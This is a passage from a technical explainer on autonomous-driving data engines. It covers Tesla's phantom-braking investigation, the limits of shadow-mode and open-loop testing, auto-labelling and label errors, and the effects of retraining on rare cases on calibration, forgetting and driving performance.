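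Tesla said in an announcement quoted by Electrek that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar, starting with May 2021 deliveries. Some Autopilot features were limited at first. Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press that Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from the affected cars because Tesla had stopped using radar in its safety systems, and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to remove its own top rating. The change also removed a useful reference for later shadow tests, since a car without radar can't check its camera measurements against radar data.

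In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars of model years 2021 and 2022. The investigation covered an estimated 416,000 cars, about which NHTSA had received 354 complaints in nine months (NHTSA, 2022). Drivers reported that the car braked suddenly at highway speed while adaptive cruise control or other Autopilot functions were on, sometimes repeatedly in one drive. NHTSA had 758 reports by 4 May, when it wrote to Tesla to ask for data (NHTSA, 2022).

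NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the regulator. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought the total to about 25,900 incidents. NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries. Typically, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds with nothing ahead in its lane, and the driver overrode the braking with the accelerator. Many complaints described sunny conditions with shadows on the road.

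The closing document suggests a link between the complaints and the removal of radar but doesn't establish a cause. It states that Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the switch to cameras only in mid-2021. It also notes that complaints to NHTSA coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage, all of which could have prompted drivers to report events they would otherwise have ignored. The document doesn't include a stronger test, which would compare the rate of sudden braking per mile in otherwise similar cars with and without radar, running comparable software.

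Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed unexpected deceleration. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. This suggests that software could reduce the problem without putting the radar back, though fading publicity may also have reduced the number of reports. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but said this did not rule out a safety defect.

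Shadow mode should be good at catching phantom braking. Until it brakes, a car that has detected an imaginary obstacle is in the same situation as a human-driven car on the same clear road, so p_current and p_new hardly differ. When the silent network detects an obstacle that isn't there, the driver carries on and the car logs a disagreement. Neither account of Karpathy's talk gives the number of times this happened in the seven rounds. The tests may have missed the problem, Tesla may have found it and judged it tolerable, or the complaints may have come from something outside the silent network, such as the software that decides when to brake.

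### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Researchers can measure the gap directly in a simulator, where they can both score a model silently and let it drive. Silent scoring, like shadow mode on live traffic, is an open-loop test, in which the model's outputs don't affect what it sees next. When the model drives, the test is closed-loop, and the simulator carries out the model's outputs and renders the view from the car's new position.

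Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, varying the training data, the network and the training method. Each model predicted a steering angle from camera images. The researchers compared each model's average squared error on recordings of an expert driver with the share of trips it completed when it steered the car. Among the better half of the models, in a town and weather absent from training, the correlation between the two measures had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Of two models with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

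They also found that the correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they included footage from two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side. Both changes show the model views that a well-driven car seldom has. In ordinary shadow mode, nobody can disturb a customer's steering for the sake of the recording, so the weaker setup is probably the closer comparison.

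Scoring methods have improved a good deal since then. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for models that other researchers had tested in both open loop and closed loop. For seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. The correlation was negative, as expected if lower error goes with better driving, but too weak to distinguish from chance.

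The result was much better for NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark. It checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Across eight models, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score. This is strong evidence that some open-loop scores are informative about driving, although with only eight models, the usual approximation gives a wide confidence interval for the correlation, from about 0.5 to 0.98.

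NAVSIM's collision-avoidance score had a correlation of 0.45 with driving performance, compared with 0.83 for its progress score. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation partly to a ceiling effect, since all eight models scored above 97% on collision avoidance. They also point to SafeDrive, a very cautious model that came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, where it lost points for driving too slowly. NAVSIM can overrate both cautious and aggressive driving, because its recorded traffic never blocks a hesitant car and never has to brake for one that cuts in.

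A fleet company usually compares successive versions of one model, and the evidence is mixed on whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving in that case. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research which found that, within a single family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as data and computing power increase. But *iPad* (2025), which compared 20 versions of a driving model saved late in its training, found that better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving, although better overall and progress scores still went with better driving. A company that chose the version with the fewest collisions in replay might therefore release a worse driver.

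Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, come closest to isolating the effect of the situations themselves. They tested models on ordinary turns at junctions, in three simulators reconstructed from real drives. Four models with a NAVSIM score planned 86% to 95% of the turns in that benchmark successfully. When the same models had to drive in the simulators, they completed 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of turns.

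For one of these models, Gao and colleagues compared the plans it made from the human's positions with those it made from its own. At the human's positions inside the junction, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames. When the model was driving, this rose to 12%. A shadow log would contain only the lower figure. Small errors were enough to cause failures. Rotating the car four degrees at the junction entrance, in the direction each model was sensitive to, made three models fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns they had passed.

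A model can also get a good open-loop score for the wrong reason. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased pedestrians from real images and checked whether six driving models changed their plans. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where that person was going to be. Restoring the pedestrian produced a clear avoiding move in only 15. A model that habitually plans short paths can look safe on such scenes without responding to the pedestrian. This test was also open-loop, so the figure is not a collision rate, but a company could easily run the same check on its shadow clips.

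These studies concern models that choose a path or a steering angle, so they apply most directly to a planner running in shadow mode. A perception module with its own output specification should be less affected, since its output for a given frame is right or wrong regardless of who or what is driving, though its average score still depends on which frames it receives.

### Shadow mode as a filter

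Despite these limitations, engineers have good reasons to use shadow mode. It endangers nobody, it reaches far more roads than a test team could, and the cars are already on the road. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes open-loop tests in general as reproducible and needing few resources, and recommends treating their scores as auxiliary indicators. Wang and colleagues estimate that open-loop tests are orders of magnitude faster than closed-loop simulation. A live shadow run isn't as reproducible, because the traffic is different each time, but engineers can replay the clips it saves.

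Harder recordings make the filter more useful. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on more varied driving than the usual public datasets contain, and the model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst. Two stronger models, UniAD and VAD, still ranked in a different order on open-loop error than on driving performance. This is roughly what one would want from a filter, which has to remove bad models but doesn't have to rank the good ones.

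A network that misses stopped vans in shadow mode, while a careful human is driving, will very likely miss them when its own planner is in control, so a company can reject it before it controls a car. Passing in shadow mode is weaker evidence than failing, because the network has been tested only in situations that careful humans get into. To test it in other situations, engineers have to let the new system drive, first in a simulator and then under supervision on the road.

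## Turning recorded clips into labels

A recorded clip needs labels before it can train a network. For perception, a label is usually a three-dimensional box giving an object's position, dimensions and heading in each frame, plus a category such as vehicle or pedestrian.

Drawing these boxes by hand is slow. The nuScenes dataset, which Motional released in 2018, contains five hours of driving and 1.4 million hand-labelled objects. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo training set with 169,000 hours of driving and 431 billion boxes. A person drawing one box a second without a break would need more than 13,000 years to produce that many, so Waymo auto-labelled most of them.

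### The advantages of labelling after the drive

The software in a car has milliseconds to process each frame and runs on a computer that must be cheap and use little power. Offline software can use a much larger network and analyse the same scene several times.

The software can also look ahead in the recording, which is probably the greater advantage. Motional gives the example of distant lights at night, which could belong to an approaching car or to street lamps. A few seconds later the answer is obvious. The length of a truck is hard to judge from behind but easy to measure once the car has overtaken it. If a pedestrian walks behind a tree and comes out on the other side, the software can infer that they were behind the tree while out of view.

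In the example of the van in low sun, offline software can start from a later frame, in which the van is 10 m ahead and clearly visible, and work backwards. If the car was 70 m further back in an earlier frame, the van was 80 m ahead of it then. The software can label the van at that position even if glare hides it completely.

This calculation assumes the van stood still. If it was rolling to a halt as the car approached, the software also has to estimate the van's motion, or it will misplace the van in the early frames. Errors in the distance travelled also carry over to the label. A 0.5% error over 70 m is 35 cm, and the van contract allows only 50 cm.

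Recordings of the same road from other days can help, because kerbs and walls stay in place and anything new stands out. Test cars can also carry sensors that customers' cars lack. Finally, people can correct the result. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) describes a system for Aurora, a driverless-truck company, in which software proposes a box for each vehicle and human labellers adjust it until it fits tightly.

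### Tesla's patent on later frames

In February 2019, Tesla applied for a patent on using later frames to label earlier ones, and it received the patent in May 2021. The patent, *Generating Ground Truth for Machine Learning from Time Series Elements* (Elluswamy, Bauch and colleagues, 2021), explains the method using lane lines on a bend. Karpathy is one of the five inventors.

The car passes three points, A, B and C. At A, its camera sees the nearest stretch of the lane lines clearly, but further away the lines curve off and become hard to make out. The labelling software takes only the near stretch from the frame at A. It takes the next stretch from the frame at B, when the car is close to it, and the last stretch from the frame at C. The software uses the car's record of its position and movement to place all three stretches on one map, including their height. It joins them into a smooth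 curve and attaches the whole curve to the frame from A as its label. The network then learns to produce the full curve from that one image.

The software uses a stretch from a given frame only if its certainty about that stretch exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it waits for a better view. A series might last 10 or 30 seconds, or longer at low speed to cover enough road.

The same method can label what other drivers do. If a car in the next lane signals, accelerates and merges during the clip, the software can label an early frame as the start of a cut-in. The recording shows the outcome, so nobody has to guess the driver's intention. A wrong forecast can also trigger the upload, and the clip then includes the information needed to correct it. The software can also label camera images with distances measured by radar. Tesla's *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*,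 a follow-up patent with the same description, claims the general method of training a model to predict from one frame a label derived from several. According to the patent, the software can create this training data without human labelling.

Some of these labels contain information that isn't in the image. If a lane line disappears over a crest, the network can only learn to continue it the way roads usually continue. This is useful for planning, but the output mixes observed stretches of the line with extrapolated ones, and the extrapolation may be wrong on an unusual road. A contract for lane perception would have to state whether its guarantee covers the hidden stretches.

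### Building boxes from lidar recordings

Lidar measures points only on the sides of an object that face the sensor. One scan of a parked minivan may show only its rear, while later scans add the side and front as the car drives past. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used these additional views to build an early offline labelling system at Waymo.

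First, a detector searches for objects in each scan. It combines the points from five consecutive scans and analyses the scene at ten rotations. A tracker links detections of the same object over time, and the software collects the lidar points near that object from every scan in which it appears. A simple classifier then uses the whole track to determine whether the object moved, with over 99% accuracy for vehicles.

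If a vehicle stood still, a network merges its points from all the scans and computes a single box, so the label doesn't jitter from frame to frame. If it moved, another network adjusts the box in each frame, using the points from neighbouring frames and the vehicle's path over a longer period.

Qi and colleagues scored the boxes by their overlap with reference boxes, which is the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. A vehicle box usually counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.7. Average precision combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. The detector scored 74.6 with a single scan and 79.7 with five scans and the rotations, and the complete system scored 84.5. At a stricter overlap threshold of 0.8, the complete system scored 57.8 and the single-scan detector scored 43.3.

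The researchers also asked three experienced labellers to relabel five recordings independently, and compared both the human and the automatic labels with the dataset's published labels:

| Average precision for vehicles | Overlap 0.7 | Overlap 0.8 | Overlap 0.8, ignoring height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 86.5 | 60.5 | 86.3 |
| Auto-labelling | 85.4 | 56.9 | 87.6 |

The software labelled about as well as the people did, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only five recordings of about 20 seconds each. At the stricter threshold, even experienced labellers scored only 60.5 out of 100 against labels that other people had produced under the same rules. Most of the disagreement was about height.

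The usual overlap threshold of 0.7 also allows a sizeable position error. If a box for a 4.5 m car is the right size but sits 0.5 m too far forward, the overlap is 0.8, and at 0.79 m it is still 0.7. A label can therefore count as correct with a position error well over the 0.5 m in the van contract.

Two years later, *DetZero* (2023) reported the first offline system to outperform the average human labels on the same five recordings. The comparison favoured the software because the people relabelled from single frames, while the published labels drew on several. DetZero's labels included fewer pedestrians than the human ones, particularly far from the car.

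More recent systems add other sources of information. Li and colleagues at Waymo used a labeller that combines several types of sensor with past and future frames and was trained on the human-labelled part of the data. They trained their perception network only on boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.3. Adding data brought diminishing returns, which they suggest was partly due to the quality of the automatic labels and the repetitiveness of driving.

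Chen and colleagues use a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to identify a vehicle's make, model and generation and supply its factory dimensions. The best model they tested identified 98.1% of vehicles correctly. Across 3,821 vehicles, the dimensions it supplied differed from the human labels by an average of 26 cm in length and 8 cm in width. The length error was only slightly smaller than the 30 cm from a simple rule that assigned a standard size to each type of vehicle, though the rule was given the correct type.

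### Measured errors in driving labels

Some of those differences were mistakes in the human labels. In one case, another object hid the front half of a Volvo SUV from the lidar, and the human label was 62 cm too short. In another, the label left out 35 cm of a Cadillac. Chen and colleagues found these mistakes by reviewing the vehicles where the model and the human label differed most, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

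Moving vehicles are harder to label accurately because a rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time. The label should give the car's position at one reference moment, but labellers tend to fit the box to points that the lidar measured slightly earlier or later.

Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, estimated this error in ten recordings from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private one. They calculated where each box should have been by requiring it to fit the motion-adjusted lidar points and follow a physically possible path. The original boxes were up to 2.5 m out of place. The standard deviation of the error along the direction of travel works out at about 0.45 m in Argoverse 2, 0.85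 m in MAN TruckScenes and 0.72 m in the private data. The error grew with the vehicle's speed, but nearby vehicles were affected as much as distant ones.

These figures probably overstate the error in ordinary city driving, because the researchers left out objects slower than 3 m/s and chose the ten Argoverse 2 recordings with the fastest traffic. Their corrected boxes are also estimates, though they contain 18% to 30% more of the motion-adjusted lidar points than the original boxes do.

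Errors of this size can change test results considerably. When Justo Miro and colleagues added similar random errors to the Argoverse 2 test labels, the same existing detector's score fell from 30.5 to 26.0, and its measured position error rose from 46 to 65 cm. The 4.5-point drop was about twice the detector's lead over another detector.

### How label errors limit a contract

A test compares the network's output with a label, whereas a contract is about the real position of the van. The two are related by a simple inequality:

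> error against the truth ≤ error against the label + the label's own error

Suppose the network's estimate of the van's position is always within 0.3 m of the label, and the label is always within 0.3 m of the van's real position. The network would pass a test that allows 0.5 m of error against the labels, but its estimate could still be up to 0.6 m from the real position, so passing doesn't show that it meets the contract. To show that, the network would have to stay within 0.2 m of the labels. If the labels can be off by 0.5 m or more, even perfect agreement with them isn't enough.

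The timing error doesn't affect the label of a stopped van, since the van doesn't move during the scan, but errors in size do. If a label leaves out 62 cm at one end of a vehicle, the centre of the box moves by 31 cm.

The inequality describes the worst case. If the two errors are independent, they often partly cancel. But a network trained on labels with a consistent error also learns that error. If every label puts the van 0.3 m too far away, a well-trained network will do the same and appear to have no error, and a network that output the true position would get a worse score.

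Missing labels cause a similar problem for the other part of the contract, that perception reports the van in at least 99.9% of encounters. Suppose the labeller misses 0.2% of stopped vans, and the network misses those too. If the network detects 99.95% of the labelled vans, it appears to meet the contract, but its true success rate is 99.75%, so it fails two and a half times as often as the contract allows. This kind of test can therefore support the claim only if the labeller's miss rate is below 0.1%. Average precision doesn't measure misses per encounter, so the scores above can't show whether any of these systems is that good.

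### When engineers change a definition

The size of a labeled box also depends on which parts of the vehicle it includes. Aurora's boxes exclude small protrusions such as side mirrors. When Chen and colleagues ran the same method on Waymo's public dataset, the average difference between predicted and labeled width rose from 8 to 25 cm, and in many cases the predicted size matched the images better than the label did. The label for one Toyota Prius was 40 cm wider than the car's factory width because it included the mirrors. A pickup's label was 92 cm too tall, apparently because of an antenna.

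Either convention works, but planning must be designed for the one perception uses. Suppose the boxes leave out mirrors, and planning allows an extra 20 cm on each side for them. If engineers then add mirrors to the labels and retrain perception, planning will allow for the mirrors twice and leave more room than necessary. The reverse change, removing mirrors from the labels when planning adds no allowance for them, is more dangerous because the car would pass 20 cm closer to other vehicles' mirrors than its designers intended. Either change could alter the meaning of "the position and size of a vehicle" while the planning code and the wording of the contract stay the same.

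Other definitions raise the same issue. Engineers may decide to label a car and its trailer as one object instead of two, or to count a hard shoulder open to traffic at rush hour as a drivable lane. Prediction would then have to forecast the path of a longer object that bends in the middle, and planning might start to use shoulders it had always avoided.

Engineers also have to relabel the old data. If they apply the new definition only to new clips, the training examples contradict each other, and the network may output separate boxes for some trailers but not others. The archive contains billions of boxes, so people can relabel only a small part of it. A practical approach is to retrain the offline labeller on that part and run it on the rest. Motional reported in 2021 that auto-labelling had cut the time to label new driving data from weeks to hours, so recomputing labels is feasible if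 the company has kept the sensor recordings.

The test set needs the same revision, or a network that correctly follows the new definition will be marked wrong. Scores from before and after the change are then comparable only if engineers retest the old network on the new labels. Engineers should also give the definition a version number and include it in the contract, so the planning team must approve any change.

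### Errors that the labeller and the network share

Auto-labelling is most useful when the labeller has information that the network in the car lacks. In the earlier example, the network missed a van on the shoulder and no trigger fired. A side camera might have a clear view of the van once the car draws level with it. Offline software could then label the van in the earlier frames, provided the company has the clip.

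An automatic labeller can make the same mistakes as the car's network. *OpenBox* (2025), which builds 3D labels from the output of networks for ordinary images, often misses objects in bad weather because those networks become unreliable. It sometimes uses a standard size for pedestrians and cyclists, whose shape changes as they move. If both the labeller and the car's network learned from human labels that left out people sitting on the ground, both may overlook them. Qi and colleagues found sitting pedestrians among the failures in their automatic labels.

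The risk is greatest in self-training, where a network learns from labels it produced itself. If it consistently misses white vans in low sun, its labels mark those places as empty road, and training on them makes the mistake harder to correct. Occasional misses do less harm, since correct labels for similar frames can outweigh them. *ALISE* (2025) revises its labels during training using a slowly changing average of the network's recent versions, and combines predictions from neighbouring frames. This should remove intermittent errors, but not an error that every version makes in every frame.

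Qi and colleagues compared self-training with training on labels from a stronger offline system, which used more computation and more frames than their real-time detector. The detector scored 59.4 on recordings from a setting that its training data didn't cover. Training on its own labels for that setting raised the score to 60.3, while training on the offline system's labels raised it to 64.2.

Engineers can find some label errors by looking for disagreements. *DriveFoundry* (2026) compares labels from fixed rules with labels from a trained model, checks that objects obey physical limits and stay consistent between frames, and sends ambiguous cases to people. Abbaspour and colleagues also recommend expert review for difficult scenes, such as bad weather or road users blocking one another from view. These checks use reviewers' time efficiently, but like triggers and shadow-mode comparisons,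 they can't find a van that every method missed or measure the overall error rate.

A random audit can do both. People relabel randomly chosen clips without seeing the automatic labels, since a reviewer who only checks existing boxes can easily overlook a missing one. As with the contract, supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked vans with no misses. Keeping automatic labels out of the test set is a related precaution. *4DLidarOpen* (2026), a public dataset, has 2,000 automatically labelled scenes for training but uses 58 human-labelled ones for validation. Human labels have errors too, as the Volvo shows, and a person looking at the same glare-filled images may miss the same van.

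A sensor in a different place can avoid that problem. Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026), in *Drones as Annotators*, use a drone to find vehicles partly hidden from a car, then use the car's lidar to measure their exact position and size. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) proposes that fixed roadside sensors supply labels to passing cars. Those sensors learn without human labels from how traffic changes over time, so they may be weaker on vehicles that stay parked.

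Neither method could cover a whole fleet's roads, but a company could use either at a few sites to measure how often its usual labeller misses a stopped van. Low sun would be a good condition to test, because a drone looking down at the road doesn't face the sun.

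## Retraining on rare cases and the gains reported

Once the clips have labels, engineers must decide how much influence to give them. Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the computer compares the network's outputs on a batch of frames with the labels and computes the loss, a number that grows as the fit gets worse. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss on that batch. A situation that seldom appears in the batches therefore has little effect on the weights.

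The simplest method is to add the new clips to the full training set and train again. Engineers can also give the new clips extra weight in training. Another option is fine-tuning, which starts from the released network and trains it for a shorter time on a selection rich in new clips.

### How much a rare frame counts

Suppose the training set holds 10 million frames, and 5,000 of them show a van stopped in low sun. Those frames are 0.05% of the data. If each batch has 256 frames, only about one batch in eight contains such a van. If engineers weight the 5,000 frames 100 times, they count as much as 500,000 ordinary ones:

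> share = (100 × 5,000) / (100 × 5,000 + 9,995,000) ≈ 4.8%

Engineers can get this effect by sampling the rare frames 100 times as often, which puts about 12 of them in each batch, or by multiplying their loss by 100. Both methods give the same average gradient, but sampling the frames more often usually makes training steadier. With a multiplied loss, most batches contain no van, and in the few that do, the van frame's gradient is multiplied by 100.

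Neither method adds information. At 30 frames a second, 5,000 frames are less than three minutes of video, and if they come from ten-second clips, they may show only 17 different vans. A network that sees the same 17 vans repeatedly can learn to recognise them and still miss others. A wrong label in one of these frames also counts 100 times. Heavy weighting is safest when the engineers already have many different examples, but they also need it least then.

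In *AIDE*, a paper on an automated data engine for object detection, Liang, Su and colleagues (2024) had people correct the network's boxes on just 10, 20 and then 30 images. They wanted to combine these with a large number of machine-made labels. According to the paper's supplement, pooling the two sets of labels causes problems if the training program samples them uniformly.

The network can also learn a false rule from the way clips are selected. If hard braking triggered most of the low-sun uploads, nearly all of them contain a stopped vehicle, and the network may learn that glare means a vehicle ahead. The remedy is to add low-sun clips of empty road. One experiment in *DriveFoundry*, the Xiaomi system discussed earlier, uses equal numbers of positive examples and similar-looking negative ones.

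### What weighting does to confidence scores

A network is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its detections are correct, so that half of the detections with a score of 0.5 are real. Planning may depend on this, for instance if the car brakes only for objects that score at least 0.5.

Weighting a class breaks the match. Consider all the image patches that look the same to the network, and let p be the share of them that really show a stopped van. If the van examples have weight w and the others have weight 1, the network's average loss for giving all these patches the score s is

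> −w × p × ln(s) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)

The loss is lowest where s/(1 − s) = w × p/(1 − p). Training therefore multiplies the odds of a van by w. Solving for p gives the real probability behind a score:

> p = s / (s + w × (1 − s))

With w = 100, an otherwise ideally calibrated network produces these scores:

| Score after weighting | Real probability of a van |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% |
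| 0.99 | 49.7% |
| 0.999 | 90.9% |

A planner that brakes when the network's score exceeds 0.5 used to brake only when a stopped vehicle was more likely than not. After the network is retrained, the same planning code brakes when the actual probability is as low as 1%. If 1,000 dark patches on the road each have a 2% chance of being a stopped vehicle, the old network scores each one 0.02 and the car drives on. The retrained network scores each one 0.67, so the car brakes for all 1,000, although about 980 are shadows.

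The formula describes weighting one class. If engineers weight whole frames instead, and those frames contain vans as often as low-sun driving in general does, the odds within low sun don't change. Clips from a hard-braking trigger don't meet that condition, so in practice weighting them has much the same effect as weighting the class. Training on equal numbers of positives and negatives also shifts the odds. If only one lookalike scene in 100 has a stopped van, a one-to-one mix is equivalent to giving the van scenes a weight of 99.

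In theory, the correction is just to divide the odds by w or raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. Real networks are never ideally calibrated, so it is better to measure how often detections at each score are real, using the random sample of ordinary driving clips described earlier. That sample will contain few cases of a rare object, so the corrected scores for it will be rough.

Average precision, the usual measure in detection research, can't reveal inflated scores because it depends only on the order in which the network ranks its detections. Multiplying all the odds by 100 leaves that order unchanged. If planning relies on the scores, the contract for perception needs a clause about them, such as "at least half of the detections scoring 0.5 are real", as well as the clauses about distance and position.

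### Forgetting

Because the same weights serve every situation, training on clips of one kind can make performance elsewhere worse, which researchers call forgetting.

A little calculus shows when this happens. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new clips, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and let g_old be the same list for the old examples. One training step of size η on the new clips subtracts η × g_new from the weights, so for a small step

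> change in the old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The product in brackets multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the sum is positive, learning the new clips also helps with the old ones, and if it is negative, the loss on the old clips goes up. *DriveFoundry* uses this expansion to explain when training a shared network on one task will help another, and notes that the sign can differ between tasks, layers and scenes.

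Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss gradients are g_new = (3, −4) on the new clips and g_old = (1, 2) on the old examples. A gradient step with η = 0.01 on the new clips alone lowers their loss by 0.25 and raises the old loss by 0.05. A step using the sum of both gradients lowers the new loss by 0.20 and leaves the old one unchanged. Keeping the old examples in the mix slows progress on the new clips but, in this case, keeps the old loss from rising.

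This is why companies keep their old data. In each round, *DriveFoundry* trains on the new corrections and a sample of earlier records, leaving out any whose labels the corrections have replaced. The Huawei model discussed below trained on one million new clips mixed with five million clips of common driving. But replay protects performance only on the kinds of cases in the old sample. If that sample has no trucks on foggy nights, nothing in the training step prevents the network from getting worse at detecting them.

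Engineers can also penalise change directly. *World Engine* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, does this while training a planner to earn a higher reward for safe and comfortable progress. It maximises

> reward − λ × KL(new model, old model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for each possible action have moved from the old model's. A larger λ keeps the two closer together. The program computes the penalty only on situations in the training mix, so, like replay, it does not cover situations outside the mix.

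### Experiments that measured detection

Two earlier company studies set the pattern for this research. In 2020, Haussmann and colleagues at NVIDIA had an algorithm choose frames for labelling from a large pool of recorded drives. These frames improved the detection of pedestrians and bicycles at night more than frames that experts chose by hand. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues at Waymo published a method called rare-example mining. *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a density-based search, which looks for objects whose internal descriptions in the network have few neighbours. People and software then label these objects, and engineers retrain the network repeatedly. Both studies used recordings and measured detection, so neither could show whether a car drove better.

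AIDE automates more of the loop. A vision-language model describes each scene, and the software compares the description with the list of classes the detector can recognize. If the description mentions something that isn't on the list, other models find and label examples. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that the descriptions may omit objects and that people still have to review all predictions for new classes. In their comparison of data engines, AIDE has no stage for gathering data or deploying the result. Its measure of success is also detection performance.

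Bogdoll and colleagues built an open-source engine that covers every stage and tested it on fisheye cameras at road junctions in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They wanted to improve detection of pedestrians and cyclists. Their starting set had 1,260 labelled examples, only 81 of them cyclists. To find more, they ran five general-purpose detectors on the camera stream and counted an object if at least three detected it. They kept only the frames with several pedestrians or cyclists, which discarded 99.34% of the stream. They labelled 100 of the remaining frames by hand, bringing the total to 2,352 examples, and trained a small detector on the original set alone and on the enlarged set.

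After this single round, average precision was 17.45% higher. But recall at the fixed confidence threshold that a deployed detector would use was 2.45% lower, so the detector missed slightly more people, which a company checking only average precision would not have noticed.

The outcome also depended on which saved version of the network the researchers picked from the same training run:

| Version chosen for | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
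|---|---|---|---|
| Best average precision | +17.45% | +4.17% | −2.45% |
| Best recall | −9.90% | −39.16% | +26.05% |
| Best balance of average precision and F1 | +14.50% | −6.08% | +12.79% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The version with the best recall found many more people, but it raised so many false alarms that it would be hard to use. Engineers should distrust this kind of gain after any retraining, since just lowering the threshold on the old network also finds more people and raises more false alarms. A fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate constant. Bogdoll and colleagues favour the balanced version.

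The figures above exclude people in crowds of more than 40. When the researchers added labels for these crowds to the training set, the best gain in average precision fell to 6.91%, although recall held steady.

The validation images were a fifth of the combined data, so they probably included views from the new camera locations, which the original detector had not been trained on. The researchers also used the same images to choose the versions and to report the results, which tends to overstate how well the chosen versions perform. The cameras were fixed, so a better detector could not change what they recorded next, as it can in a car.

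### Experiments that measured driving

A planner that learns from clips needs examples of what to do as well as of what is in the scene. Drivers' takeovers are one possible source, but *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) argues that planners trained only on the period after the takeover have thin safety margins. In the van example, the driver took over about 45 m from the van and braked hard. A planner that imitates this recording learns to brake hard at 45 m, when it should start braking earlier. The paper's method adds language-based training signals from before the takeover and lets the model practise in reconstructions of the scene.

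This kind of practice is part of post-training, a stage that follows the initial training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* defines the aim of this stage as closed-loop behaviour rather than a good fit to recordings. *World Engine* is the most informative experiment of this type because it compares several ways of using the same rare cases.

The researchers began with a planner with 58.3 million weights, trained on half of a public set of 103,288 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. They ran it on its own training scenes and found 5,340 in which its planned path hit something or left the road. Software rebuilt these scenes as three-dimensional models that it could render from new camera positions. A second model generated new behaviour for the surrounding traffic, so one recorded near miss became many variations. The planner then drove in these scenes and was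 trained by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that earn a higher reward. This took 11 hours on eight processors, compared with 179 hours for the original training.

The test used 288 difficult scenes from drives not in the training data. In open loop, the planned paths were graded with the NAVSIM score described earlier. In closed loop, the planner drove for four seconds and succeeded if it stayed on the road and hit nothing.

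| Further training | Common scenes, open loop | Rare scenes, open loop | Rare scenes, closed-loop success | Rare scenes, closed-loop progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Imitation of recorded rare scenes | 87.5 | 52.6 | 74.5% | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement, recorded common scenes | 87.7 | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Reinforcement, recorded rare scenes | 88.5 | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
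| Reinforcement, synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.6 | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Reinforcement, planner drives in rebuilt rare scenes | 88.5 | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| The same, with generated traffic | 89.0 | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The row for recorded rare scenes is the most relevant to the data engine because a fleet uploads scenes of this kind. Training on them raised the open-loop score on rare scenes by 12 points, but the success rate barely changed when the planner had to drive, since the difference between 73.7% and 73.4% is about one scene. Success improved clearly only when the training included situations that nobody had recorded. As with shadow mode, this limitation applies mainly to planners, and a perception network may gain more from recorded clips.

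The synthetic replays show two side effects of training on rare cases. The success rate rose to 87.2%, but progress fell by 30%, so the planner avoided accidents partly by covering less distance. The score on common scenes also dropped by three points, which looks like forgetting. The complete method avoided both problems, though its planner still made less progress than the one trained without generated traffic.

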